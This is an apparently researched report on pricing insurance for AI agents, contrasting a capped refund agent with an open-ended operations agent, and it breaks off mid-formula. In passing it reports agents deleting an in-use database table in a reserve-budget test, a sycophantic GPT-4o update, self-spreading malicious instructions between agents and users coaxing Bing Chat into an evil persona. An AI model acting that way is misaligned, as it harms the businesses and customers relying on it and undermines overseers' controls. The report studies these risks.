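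The number of features is also partly the insurer's choice. The team's own score reduces a trace of any length to a single number, and an insurer could do the same for the operations agent. Xu and colleagues anticipate this objection and concede that prediction is possible in principle. But they argue that without a defined role, an adjuster couldn't verify why a trace belongs in a particular risk class, and a customer couldn't know which activities the premium covers.

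This argument about contracts is reasonable, and stronger than the one from the theorem. If a policy covers "reducing customer losses", the shop and the insurer could easily disagree about whether it covers an odd deal with a supplier. But the insurer could instead define coverage by the agent's permissions and the type of loss. For example, it could cover wrong payments of up to $10,000, whatever the agent was trying to achieve.

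The theorem also assumes that episodes are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. A new model changes the distribution for both shops, and the same paper shows that a fault in a shared model causes losses that don't average out across customers. Otherwise the refund agent fits the assumption fairly well, because each case starts afresh. An insurer could divide the operations agent's continuous run into days, but the emails it sends one day affect its work the next. Pricing by trace should therefore be more reliable for the refund agent, although nobody has proved that the operations agent can't be priced.

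### Charging for each action before it happens

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes quoting a price for every consequential action just before it runs. The agent never holds the password to the database or the payment service. It proposes an action, and a separate program places it in one of seven classes: reading, adding data, changing data, destroying data, small payments, large payments, and commitments to outsiders.

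The riskier classes of action have a safe default. For example, a large refund becomes a draft for a person to approve, and deleting a table becomes a note in the log. The program estimates how much more the action could cost than its safe default, adds a margin, and compares the total with what is left in a reserve budget. If there is enough left to cover the total, the action goes ahead and uses up part of the budget. If not, the program usually carries out the safe default.

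Chen measured the budget needed for the program to release half of the authority that agents requested. A simulated refund agent needed 289 units, and agents maintaining a database needed 6,457, or 22 times as many. The two settings resemble the two shops, but the ratio is a poor guide to premiums. The refund simulation had only five scenarios, and the units depend on costs that Chen assigned. Deleting one table alone took about 6,400 units. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the database agents failed to reach half within the budgets tested, which conflicts with the 6,457. The database agents also had specified tasks, such as clearing out old rows, so the ratio reflects how much they could destroy, not how broad their goals were.

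A small live test is more informative about the models. Three models each attempted two database tasks. With a budget of 500 units, the program prevented the loss in all 30 runs. A budget of 6,500 units was enough for an agent to delete a table that was still in use. Two OpenAI models each did so in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. The models had the same permissions and budget, so an underwriter has reason to record which model an agent uses, though five runs per model are too few to set a price.

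Chen also found that a $500 refund required a reserve of 675 units, while ten $50 coupons required none because each counted as a small payment. A later version of the contract closed this loophole by adding up payments to the same customer over a period. Without such a rule, a small-payment threshold of $200 could let all the refund agent's payments through without a charge.

The budget would put a ceiling on the operations agent's losses, which otherwise have none. Chen proves that total losses will stay within total reserves with a chosen probability, such as 95%, if the reserve for each action is reliable enough. The main version spreads the permitted 5% chance of error evenly over all the actions. With 100,000 actions, each reserve could have only a one-in-two-million chance of being too small, and nobody has the loss data to set reserves that precisely. An agent with no end date also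 has no fixed number of actions to spread the error over, so the insurer would have to renew the budget every month or so.

*Quantifying Trust* (2026) also applies financial tools such as escrow and collateral to agents' transactions. In escrow, a third party holds the payment until someone verifies delivery. With collateral, the party doing the work puts up money or assets that it forfeits if it fails. These tools might suit an $80,000 invoice, but for a $150 refund they would probably cost more to arrange than they could save.

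### What car insurers have done

Car insurers already set prices using telematics, the automatic recording of how people drive. NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* describes two ways the American insurer Lemonade does this. In Arizona, Washington and Oregon, it measures exposure, charging a base rate plus a few cents a mile. In seven other states, the price depends on the customer's driving behaviour.

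An insurer could begin with exposure, which is much easier to measure. It could count payments, emails and database changes and charge a separate rate for each, without scoring how dangerous each run looked. Trout and colleagues recommend using telemetry, which is usage data that a running system sends automatically. Model providers already hold much of this data. It could show which tools an agent calls and in what order, how often it takes high-impact actions, and whether it requests human approval when it is meant to. It could also show whether an agent has drifted into new work, for example if a support agent has begun to give financial advice. This would help with moral hazard, because the insurer would learn of the wider role during the policy year instead of after a claim.

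In January 2026, Claims Journal (2026) reported that the insurer Lemonade was cutting its per-mile rate by about half when Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, was engaged. Lemonade uses data from the car to distinguish those miles from the ones a person drives, and its models also account for the software version. An insurer could likewise charge a shop one rate while its agent works through a fixed list of tasks and a higher rate while the agent pursues a broad goal.

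The evidence for the size of the discount is thin. Lemonade bases it on Tesla data, which the insurer says show that these miles are twice as safe as manual driving. InsideEVs found it unclear which data Lemonade was relying on. Tesla's own insurance business, which should know the software at least as well as Lemonade does, offered a discount of up to 10%, according to Electrek. Drivers may also use the software more on easy roads, which would make it look safer than it is. The case shows that an insurer can sell cover at two rates before anyone has publicly established how far apart the rates should be.

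Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has better evidence. With the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo (2024) compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a human-driven baseline of more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims per mile. They also did better than a benchmark of newer cars with human drivers, so vehicle age doesn't fully explain the difference. Waymo has an interest in the result, but insurers use and understand claims data. At 12,000 miles per car a year, 25.3 million miles is only about 2,100 car-years, which was enough to show a difference this large.

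This approach could also work for the refund shop. The unit of exposure would be a refund case, and an insurer could compare the agent's errors per thousand cases with those of human clerks. The operations agent has no equivalent of a mile, because it may read reports on Monday and rewrite the price list on Tuesday. It also has no obvious human counterpart for comparison. Waymo's software has a defined job, driving passengers around a few cities, so its record is a precedent for pricing a capable system in a bounded role.

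### Why the logs may stay private

Records of an agent's work are more sensitive than mileage. The operations agent's traces would contain staff emails and customers' details. Chen's design partly solves this by keeping the full working log separate from a permanent audit record. The audit record holds the class of each action, the reserve, the decision and hashes, which are short codes computed from the contents. An insurer could use the hashes to check later that the shop hasn't altered its log, without reading every email in the meantime.

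Customers also worry that an insurer will use their data against them. Joerg Proeve, a former chief operating officer of a cyber insurance firm, describes this fear in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. If the operations agent's log showed that the manager had dismissed three warnings before an $80,000 mistake, the shop might expect the insurer to refuse the claim. Trout and colleagues describe a related problem, in which companies bury investigators' findings after an incident because the findings could be evidence of negligence.

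Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers charge meaningfully lower premiums to customers who give them deeper access. A 20% discount would save the refund shop about $620 a year. If the shop has a 1% chance of a $200,000 claim, sharing its logs would be worthwhile on average unless doing so raised the chance of the insurer refusing the claim by more than 31 percentage points. The same threshold applies to the operations shop, since its premium and expected loss are both three times as high. A cautious owner might still decline, because the saving is small and a refused claim could close the business.

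Insurers also have reasons to avoid looking at agents' records. In cyber insurance, according to Proeve, an insurer that finds a weakness in a customer's network and does nothing may face a claim for professional negligence. An insurer receiving live traces from thousands of shops would see suspicious actions every day, and would have to investigate them or explain later why it hadn't. The policy could state which alerts the insurer must act on and how it may use logs in a dispute. Proeve also knows of no public demonstration that links an AI signal to the frequency of losses, then to their cost, and then to the results of a whole portfolio. Xu and colleagues have set out such a chain, but they used rules in place of actual claims.

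### A price that arrives after the work

A shop wants to know its premium in advance, but a trace is complete only when the agent has finished. Xu and colleagues describe a premium that starts at a typical level for the task and changes with each step. In their database example, it would rise to nearly five times its starting level at the ninth step. They would write the formula into the contract beforehand and add a clause to stop customers halting a run just before a risky action and restarting it at the lower price. Even so, a customer whose premium jumps just as its agent does something dangerous loses some of the certainty that people buy insurance for.

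Drivers who pay by the mile accept a variable bill, but they know the rate and decide how far to drive. The operations shop's manager could know the rate for each payment but not how many payments the agent will make.

An insurer could avoid this problem by using last quarter's traces to set next quarter's premium. That should work for the refund agent, whose next 45,000 cases will probably resemble the last 45,000 unless the model changes. The operations agent might spend one quarter answering complaints and the next negotiating with suppliers, so its old traces are less useful for predicting its risk. To offer a fixed price for that agent, the insurer would probably have to limit the number and size of payments the premium covers and require a person to approve any payment beyond those limits.

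## Adding a charge for losses that strike many customers at once

Claims, tests and traces help an insurer judge how one shop's agent will behave. The insurer must also consider how many of its customers could have a loss in the same week. If thousands of agents failed together, the claims could ruin an insurer even if it had priced each shop's policy correctly. Such losses are correlated, meaning that a shared cause makes them strike many policyholders together. Insurers call this danger accumulation risk and add a charge for it to the premium.

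### Why a large portfolio smooths out only some losses

Suppose each shop has a 5% chance each year of a $200,000 claim, regardless of what happens to the others. The expected loss is $10,000 a shop. The standard deviation is about $43,600 for a single shop, but the average across many shops varies much less because high losses at some shops are offset by low losses at others. The standard deviation of the average is about $4,360 for 100 shops and $436 for 10,000. An insurer with 10,000 shops can therefore expect the average loss to fall within about $850 of $10,000 in 19 years out of 20.

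A shared fault doesn't cancel out. Xu and colleagues model it as an event that has a chance *q* of happening each year and affects every customer when it does. Let *μ*₀ be the average cost per customer in an ordinary year and *μ*₁ the average in a fault year. Let *σ*₀² and *σ*₁² be the variance of a single customer's cost in each kind of year. With *N* customers, the variance of the average cost is:

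((1 − *q*)*σ*₀² + *qσ*₁²) ÷ *N* + *q*(1 − *q*)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)²

As the insurer adds customers, the part divided by *N* shrinks toward zero while the rest stays the same. If *q* is 1% and a fault adds $50,000 to the average cost per shop, the part that stays the same gives, alone, a standard deviation of about $4,975. If a fault adds $500,000, it gives about $49,750.

Xu and colleagues also prove that if an insurer's money per customer falls short of *μ*₁ by some fixed amount, its chance of being unable to pay stays at about *q* or higher, even with millions of customers. Selling more policies makes an insurer safer against separate losses but not against a fault that all its customers share.

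### What many shops could have in common

The two shops rent the same model, and thousands of other businesses may rent it too. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of deployments, so at least one must account for more than a quarter.

A faulty update at one provider could affect all these customers at about the same time. In 2025 OpenAI made its model GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found it sycophantic. Suppose a similar update led a shop's refund agent, which handles 500 cases a day, to pay one case in ten wrongly, at an average of $60. The shop would lose $21,000 in a week. One such claim would be modest, but the insurer might receive one from every shop whose refund agent runs on the model.

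Providers can also change the risk without making a mistake. They retire models that many businesses rely on, and a new release can give every agent built on it new abilities.

Outages are another shared cause of losses. Trout and colleagues report that three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on. An outage would leave the refund shop's customers waiting and might interrupt the operations agent halfway through a job, but neither agent could make a wrong payment while it was down. The cost would depend mainly on how much each shop relied on its agent, so a broad goal wouldn't necessarily raise it.

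Many agents may also share a security weakness. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Others have demonstrated malicious instructions that copy themselves from one agent to another. Trout and colleagues note that security researchers found most of the known flaws before anyone exploited them at scale, and that developers rebuild the technology often, which gives a hidden weakness less time to do harm.

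Agents can also cause trouble by interacting. In 2023, users persuaded Microsoft's Bing Chat to play an evil character and posted its replies online. The chatbot then found those posts and used them in later conversations, which made the character easier to bring out. An operations agent that negotiates with suppliers' agents could get into a similar loop. The refund agent has less freedom, but customers may use their own agents, and a trick that wins a refund from one shop could quickly spread to others. Trout and colleagues think that at most fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

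Finally, a court could change the law for everyone at once. A ruling that made shops liable for whatever their agents tell customers might cost the refund shop more, because its agent talks to more customers. Open-ended agents are therefore the worse risk mainly when the shared cause is a fault that leads agents to misuse their permissions.

### What a shared fault adds to the price

A simple example shows how such a fault could affect the two premiums. Assume that both agents cost $10,000 in an ordinary year, so that any difference in price comes from the shared fault alone. The fault has a 1% chance of happening each year. In a fault year the refund agent costs $60,000 and the operations agent $510,000. The expected losses are:

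refund agent: 0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $60,000 = $10,500

operations agent: 0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $510,000 = $15,000

The insurer must also be able to pay if the fault happens. Suppose it holds enough capital for a 1-in-200 year, meaning a year so bad that only one in 200 is worse. European Union rules use the same standard. Premiums already cover the expected loss, so capital has to cover only the excess. If investors want a return of 10% a year on that capital, then:

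price before expenses = expected loss + 10% × (loss in a 1-in-200 year − expected loss)

With a 1% chance of a fault, the worst year in 200 is a year with a fault. The refund agent needs $49,500 of capital, which costs $4,950 a year, so its price is $15,450. The operations agent needs $495,000 of capital, which costs $49,500 a year, so its price is $64,500. The operations agent's price is more than four times the refund agent's, although its expected loss is only 1.4 times as high.

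If the fault instead has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, the expected losses fall slightly, to $10,200 and $12,000. The fault now happens less than once in 200 years, so the 1-in-200 year does not include the fault and the insurer holds no capital for it. The prices then equal the expected losses, and the gap between them shrinks to only $1,800.

The 1-in-200 measure is too sensitive to small changes in the estimated chance of the fault. If an actuary's estimate moved from 0.49% to 0.51%, the operations agent's price would jump from about $12,450 to about $62,300. A common alternative is to average the losses in the worst 0.5% of years. If the fault has a 0.4% chance, it occurs in four-fifths of those years, so the operations agent's average loss across the worst 0.5% is $410,000 and its price is $51,800.

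| Chance of a fault | Capital covers | Refund agent | Operations agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Loss in a 1-in-200 year | $15,450 | $64,500 | 4.2 |
| 0.4% | Loss in a 1-in-200 year | $10,200 | $12,000 | 1.2 |
| 0.4% | Average of the worst 0.5% of years | $14,180 | $51,800 | 3.7 |
| 0.1% | Average of the worst 0.5% of years | $11,045 | $20,450 | 1.9 |

Averaging removes the sudden jump, but the price still depends heavily on the chance of a fault. When that chance falls from 0.4% to 0.1%, the operations agent's price falls by more than half.

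Nobody can estimate such a small chance well. Data from 10,000 shops would help the insurer estimate losses that strike shops separately, but if all the shops use one model, each year gives only one observation of whether that model had a serious shared fault. Ten years without one would be 90% likely if the annual chance were 1%, and 96% likely if it were 0.4%, so such a record would barely help to distinguish the two. The insurer would need about 300 years without a fault to rule out a 1% chance with 95% confidence, and no model will be in use for that long. Zhu warns that shared dependencies may cause correlated losses long before claims data reveal them.

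The example also shows a problem with charging every customer the same percentage for accumulation risk, as Trout and colleagues' premium formula does with its accumulation loading, a multiplier. If the fault has a 1% chance of occurring, the correct multiplier is about 1.5 for the refund agent and 4.3 for the operations agent. An insurer that applied one multiplier to every customer on the model would overcharge the refund shop or undercharge the operations shop.

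### Whether a second provider would help

An insurer could reduce the capital it needs by spreading its customers across several providers. Suppose it divides them equally among three models, each with a 1% chance of a fault. If the faults are independent, only one model fails in the 1-in-200 year, affecting a third of customers. The prices fall to about $12,120 for the refund agent and $31,170 for the operations agent. If the three models always fail together, the prices return to $15,450 and $64,500.

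Trout and colleagues give two reasons to expect some protection from this kind of diversity. Each provider maintains several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps most in an outage, because everyone notices that the main model has stopped. It helps much less when a fault leaves the agent running and making plausible mistakes, because nobody knows to switch.

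A backup model may also make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. (A correlation of 0 means the errors have no linear relationship, and 1 means they move together perfectly.) The average was 0.78 after the researchers removed questions whose answers might have leaked into the models' training data. Based on earlier research, the study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors.

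At a correlation of 0.77, three models provide little diversity. If their errors are equally variable, averaging the three forecasts reduces error variance by about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so better models may fail less often but in more similar ways. According to the study, some of this agreement may arise because good models prefer wrong answers that are closer to the truth, which would be less worrying.

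Neither result measures how often insured agents would fail together. A surprising event makes most forecasters wrong at once, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Each provider releases its own updates, so a faulty update at OpenAI wouldn't automatically appear at Google. A second provider should therefore help more against faulty updates and outages than against a trick that exploits a weakness common to all models. The true prices for a portfolio spread over three models probably lie between the two pairs above, but this research can't show where.

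### Are customers on the same model one risk?

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that pooling stops working when customers share a model, because the pool becomes "one large insured rather than a thousand small ones." It quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that leads to 1,000 or 10,000 losses. From this, one might argue that if a single fault can reach every customer on a model, the insurer has only one risk to price and should ignore how each shop uses its agent.

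The argument is right about timing, since the fault in the example affects both kinds of agent in the same year and refund shops don't offset the losses of operations shops. But the two kinds of shop can lose different amounts. If an insurer covered 5,000 of each, a fault year would cost $2.85 billion, and operations shops would account for $2.55 billion of that, or almost 90%. If the insurer treated the pool as one risk and charged every shop the same, each would pay about $39,975. That is 2.6 times the cost of a refund shop's own losses and capital, so refund shops would have good reason to leave.

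The refund agent's advantage depends on its limits still working during the fault. Its extra $50,000 in a fault year is only 250 wrong refunds at the $200 cap. Without a daily limit, an agent that approved all 500 of its daily requests could pay out that much in half a day and $700,000 in a week, more than the operations agent's loss in the example. For a shared fault, the daily limit and the time staff take to notice therefore matter more than the cap on each refund.

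A faulty model can't remove a limit in a shop's own payment software. But if thousands of shops rent the same refund agent and its supplier enforces all their limits, a bug in the supplier's software could remove every limit at once. Bounded agents may be especially vulnerable to this because they do standard jobs, so many shops can use the same product. An insurer should give a shop less credit for a limit if the same supplier enforces the limits of many other shops.

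Spending limits also don't help with a data leak like the one researchers found possible on Agentforce. A shop with a narrow agent and a large customer database could lose more from such a leak than a shop with a broad agent and few customers. The insurer therefore has to estimate severity separately for each kind of shared fault.

### What the CrowdStrike outage cost

The severity of losses from a single event can vary widely between industries. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), by Parametrix, which monitors and insures cloud services, estimates the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The average loss was $44 million per company, but industry averages ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines, about 24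 times as much.

That supports the case for different shared-loss charges, but it doesn't show that permissions explain the differences, because airlines and manufacturers differ in size and in how much they depend on working computers from hour to hour. The industry with the highest loss per company also did not have the highest total loss. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* gives Parametrix's totals as $1.94 billion for healthcare, $1.15 billion for finance and $0.86 billion for air travel. An insurer could likewise lose more in total on many refund agents than on a few operations agents.

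Insurers paid for only a small part of the damage. The main estimates cover different groups of companies:

| Estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft (Parametrix) | $5.4 billion |
| Part of those losses that cyber insurance would cover (Parametrix) | $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion |
| Insured losses across the cyber insurance market (CyberCube) | $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion |
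| All US losses (sources cited by Trout and colleagues) | Some tens of billions |

The figure from CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk, was preliminary. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the outage might still be the largest single loss in about 20 years of cyber insurance. Gorelick (2024) reported that estimates from CyberCube and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter also indicated that the vast majority of the damage was uninsured.

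Cohn (2024), in *Fortune 500 Firms To See $5.4 Billion In CrowdStrike Losses*, reported that the ratings agency Fitch expected insurers to avoid any major financial impact from the CrowdStrike outage, and that Beazley, a large cyber insurer, kept its forecast for underwriting profitability. But insurance covered only a small share of the losses, which Parametrix attributes to low policy limits and to the large losses that companies had agreed to bear themselves. The outage therefore shows that insurers can survive an event that strikes many customers at once when their policies cover little of the loss, but it is weaker evidence that they could afford to cover most of it.

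Diversity across industries also helped. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) finds that the outage affected every Fortune 500 airline but affected software companies less, and suggests that insurers should spread their business across industries that rely on different suppliers. That will be harder with agents if airlines, hospitals and shops all rent models from the same three companies.

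Insurers can learn very little from the outage about how often to expect such events. One loss of this size in 20 years is compatible with an annual chance anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. Even that range doesn't account for how the event was selected, since any 20-year period has a largest loss and people discuss this one because of its size. The range includes every annual chance in the table of prices, where the operations agent costs from two to four times as much to insure as the refund agent.

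CSIS argues that cyber losses are easier to contain than losses from AI models, since a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to every other company with the same software. That is true of many breaches, but CSIS also cites the CrowdStrike outage, in which one failure hit many companies. Insurers have some experience with shared software faults, but much less with software that can keep making payments after it has gone wrong.

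### How much private insurers could pay

Trout and colleagues estimate that a shared loss becomes too large for private insurers at about $50 billion. They expect private markets to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below that threshold and virtually none above it. On their figures, the CrowdStrike outage was below the threshold. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the United States roughly $150 billion in today's money and the COVID-19 pandemic cost the country about $20 trillion, both well above the threshold.

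The threshold is approximate, but losses reach it much sooner when each one is severe. In the example, a fault that affected 100,000 refund agents would cost $6 billion, which the private market could probably absorb. The same fault in 100,000 operations agents would cost $51 billion. The market could therefore cover about eight times as many refund agents as operations agents before it reached its limit.

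Governments have helped to insure other large shared losses. Britain created Pool Re, a pool for terrorism insurance, in 1993 after bombings in London led reinsurers to withdraw from that market, according to CSIS. The United States set up a federal scheme for terrorism losses in 2002. CSIS favours something similar for AI but thinks it would be more complicated, because a reactor accident happens at a known site, whereas a fault in a model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with no common regulator. Before paying, a government would have to decide which of those losses the model had caused.

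For now, Trout and colleagues consider accumulation risk from AI "low or manageable through exclusions." They reason that most deployments are still narrow and the market is young, so one failure is unlikely to spread across a large portfolio. They expect this to change quickly as businesses grow more dependent on a few providers and give agents more important work. CSIS sounds more worried, saying that no insurer has yet priced the risk credibly. The two views are compatible because a risk can be small today even if nobody knows how to price it.

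A risk can also be "manageable through exclusions" without being "low". If an insurer excluded failures at the model provider, each agent in the example would cost it $10,000 a year, and it would have no reason to charge different premiums. The fault would be just as likely, but each shop would have to pay for its own damage.

Trout and colleagues' reason for optimism supports treating the two shops differently. If accumulation risk is low partly because most agents have narrow jobs, agents with wide permissions are most likely to raise it. An insurer can act on this without knowing the chance of a fault. Zhu recommends limits on total exposure that take account of shared providers, platforms and software. An insurer that could afford to lose $600 million from a fault in one model could cover either 10,000 refund agents or about 1,180 operations agents. Each operations agent uses 8.5 times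 as much of that capacity as a refund agent, which is a reason to charge more for it or accept fewer of them. The insurer still has to estimate the loss in a fault year. The refund shop can support its estimate with a daily limit and a record of how often staff check the accounts, but the operations shop has no comparable limit.

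## Quoting a price or restricting cover: what insurers do now

An underwriter who can't calculate a premium for the operations agent still has to answer the shop's application. In 2026 most insurers either charged their usual premium for a policy that didn't mention AI or prepared to exclude AI. A smaller group sold cover written for AI.

### Policies that never mention AI

Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy written for something else might pay for a loss that an AI system causes. Trout and colleagues believe the vast majority of agent risk falls under such policies. For example, the law firm Fenwick says a cyber policy could pay for a data breach involving an AI system, and an errors-and-omissions policy, which covers mistakes that cost other people money, could pay when software fails.

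The price of these policies usually doesn't depend on the agent. Proeve writes in Insurance Thought Leadership that technology companies can buy ordinary errors-and-omissions cover with an added AI clause, at a premium based on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims. Under that formula, two companies in the same industry with the same revenue, headcount and claims record would pay the same premium, even if only one gave its agent access to payments.

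Silent cover may also fail when a shop needs it. CSIS reports advice that security chiefs check how their policies define a "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the insurer might not pay when an agent deletes a database. CSIS also notes that cover for lost money or other financial assets requires a separate crime policy, which most businesses don't carry. An $80,000 payment to a fraudulent supplier, the kind of loss that most clearly separates the two shops, might therefore be uninsured.

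### Exclusions that treat a chatbot and an agent alike

Many US insurers build their policies from standard forms written by Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO). Since January 2026, they have been able to add ISO's generative AI exclusions. The broadest exclusion removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI.

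*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big “I”, the trade association for independent insurance agents, gives ISO's definition of generative AI as any machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, in the newsletter insuranceintel, points out that this includes much more than chatbots. Both shops' agents fit the definition, and so does a chatbot that only tells customers the opening hours. Because the definition depends on what a model can produce, the first shop's $200 cap doesn't count in its favour, and the second shop couldn't restore its cover by removing its agent's access to payments.

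Even without the exclusion, these two shops' general liability insurance would rarely pay for a mistaken refund, because it mainly covers injury and damage. The exclusion would matter if the operations agent emailed suppliers a false accusation about a competitor.

Some insurers go further. W. R. Berkley has an exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of other people's money. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS observes that Berkley could invoke it even if a claimant only alleged that AI was involved.

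ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI. These could finally distinguish agents from chatbots, but they would still treat the refund agent and the operations agent alike unless the wording refers to permissions or the size of payments. A few insurers already name autonomous agents in their own definitions, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, but they list them with language models and image generators and exclude them all.

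State regulators have mostly let insurers exclude AI-related damage. By April 2026 they had approved more than 80% of requests to do so, according to reporting by The Information that CSIS cites. The Big "I" article on filing trends cites data from the firm Insuraviews showing that regulators approved just over 41% of filings from January to 21 April and rejected less than 1%. If most of the remaining filings were still awaiting a decision, the two sets of figures are broadly consistent. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that there were 4,078 state-level exclusion records by the end of July, up from none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 of them were in force.

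Approval only gives an insurer the right to use a form. AIG has said it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write ISO's forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Lam argues that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse some customers altogether. This is a fair point for the refund shop, which would rather lose cover for AI than for customers injured on its premises. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer in the same article, thinks some insurers will cover the AI risk for an additional premium instead of excluding it, because customers may avoid policies with aggressive exclusions.

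### Policies written for AI

Affirmative cover expressly insures AI losses. Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offer the largest limits, up to $25 million and $50 million per customer respectively. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* puts the smallest limits at $2 million and annual premiums at a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Nobody can tell from the premium range whether autonomy affects the price without knowing each customer's size and limit.

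AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not users of other companies' services. The two shops both rent their model, so neither would qualify. Testudo, by contrast, set out to insure businesses that build vendors' AI into their operations and to turn away the developers. It also promised not to conduct invasive, time-consuming audits, which will please applicants but gives an underwriter less information when two shops describe their agents in similar words.

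### Does anyone charge for autonomy?

The cyber insurer Cowbell comes closest to pricing the difference between bounded and open-ended agents. In July 2026 it added three AI measures (observability, autonomy and governance) to the eight factors in its risk rating. Like Zhu, Cowbell argues that the risk depends on both the model and how a business uses it.

The headings are a little misleading. The "autonomy" factor mostly measures reliability, such as hallucination rates and resistance to prompt injection. The "observability" factor includes how important the system's decisions are and whether a person can interrupt or reverse them. Cowbell's examples of high exposure include agents that execute financial transactions or approve customer requests, so both shops' agents would score as exposed. The operations agent might still score worse because it can access more data and makes larger decisions.

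Cowbell's announcement doesn't attach a rate, surcharge or discount to any of these scores. Cowbell's *AI and Insurance* predicts that the new factors "will redefine" how AI risk is priced.

Brokers also describe autonomy as something that may affect pricing in the future. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports that the broker Lockton warned in November 2026 that autonomous transactions could lead to different underwriting and pricing as human safeguards lose their effectiveness. Lockton would have had less reason to raise this possibility if insurers already had an established surcharge for autonomous payments.

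Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, find that current public products don't appear to price an agent's configuration directly. The configuration they discuss is the "lethal trifecta", which combines the three powers in the earlier "rule of two" but counts only external communication as the third. The operations agent has all three, but the refund agent may lack the third if its software lets it send only fixed messages. One question on an application form could therefore distinguish the shops, but Leung and colleagues recommend using it to select customers and set conditions before trying to base a price on it.

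None of these sources gives a rate that rises with an agent's autonomy. Lemonade publishes a price difference for Tesla's driving software, but it charges less when the software is driving.

### Can private insurers cover this risk at all?

Insurers have standard criteria for judging whether a risk is insurable, which the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. Among them are that losses happen at random, that the largest possible loss is bearable, and that the insurer knows enough about the customer. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, applied nine such criteria to generative AI. CSIS reports that it failed three, struggled with five and passed one. CSIS lists maximum possible loss and information asymmetry among the failures, but gives the third as average loss in one place and loss frequency in another.

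CSIS illustrates the problem with average loss by listing AI losses from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for a copyright settlement by Anthropic. It attributes them to the same failure, confident generation of false content. That is hard to accept, because the copyright case concerned how a developer obtained its training material. Neither shop could incur a loss like that by running an agent. Much of the range comes from putting very different activities in one class. The refund agent would do far better on both maximum and average loss if assessed separately, particularly with a daily limit on payments.

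Leung and colleagues divide the market more finely, comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public material up to May 2026. Of the 461 combinations where they could identify a position, 52.7% offered express cover, 27.5% were silent and 19.7% were exclusions. The market appears much less generous in a table the Geneva Association adapted from work by Aon, where standard business policies excluded 90 of 112 combinations of AI risk and type of insurance. The results differ largely because more than half of the 26 products were designed to cover AI. Leung and colleagues also counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, and they warn that the share covered would be smaller if judged by the contracts themselves.

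They then judged representative threats against six criteria condensed from Berliner's. Hallucination met all six, while a failure at a shared model provider violated three: independent losses, a bounded maximum loss, and an affordable premium. So the same agent can be insurable for one cause of loss and uninsurable for another. The refund agent's ordinary mistakes resemble the hallucination case. The operations agent can make ordinary mistakes too, but the threats are defined by what goes wrong, so a hallucination gets the same ratings whether it leads to a $150 refund or an $80,000 payment.

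A companion study by the same group matched the 55 threats with 3,054 public incidents. Seven products expressly covered model drift, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, for which the study found no incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Public incidents are a poor guide to claims, but the mismatch suggests that insurers have started with losses they can define clearly, as Munich Re did with its performance guarantee, an approach that favours bounded deployments.

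### Letting customers sort themselves

An insurer that can't tell risky customers from safe ones may be able to get them to reveal which they are by offering a choice of two contracts. The economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz described such a market in 1976. One contract provides full cover at a high price per dollar of cover, and the other provides only a little cover at a low price per dollar. Risky customers choose full cover because they are more likely to need the money, and safe customers choose the contract with less cover.

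The cheap contract has to be thin enough that risky customers don't want it. Suppose a customer has wealth *W* and may suffer a loss *L*. The chance of the loss is *p* for a safe customer and *r* for a risky one, and *U* measures how much the customer values a given amount of wealth. If *C* is the cover in the cheap contract, and prices equal expected claims, then risky customers will choose full cover as long as:

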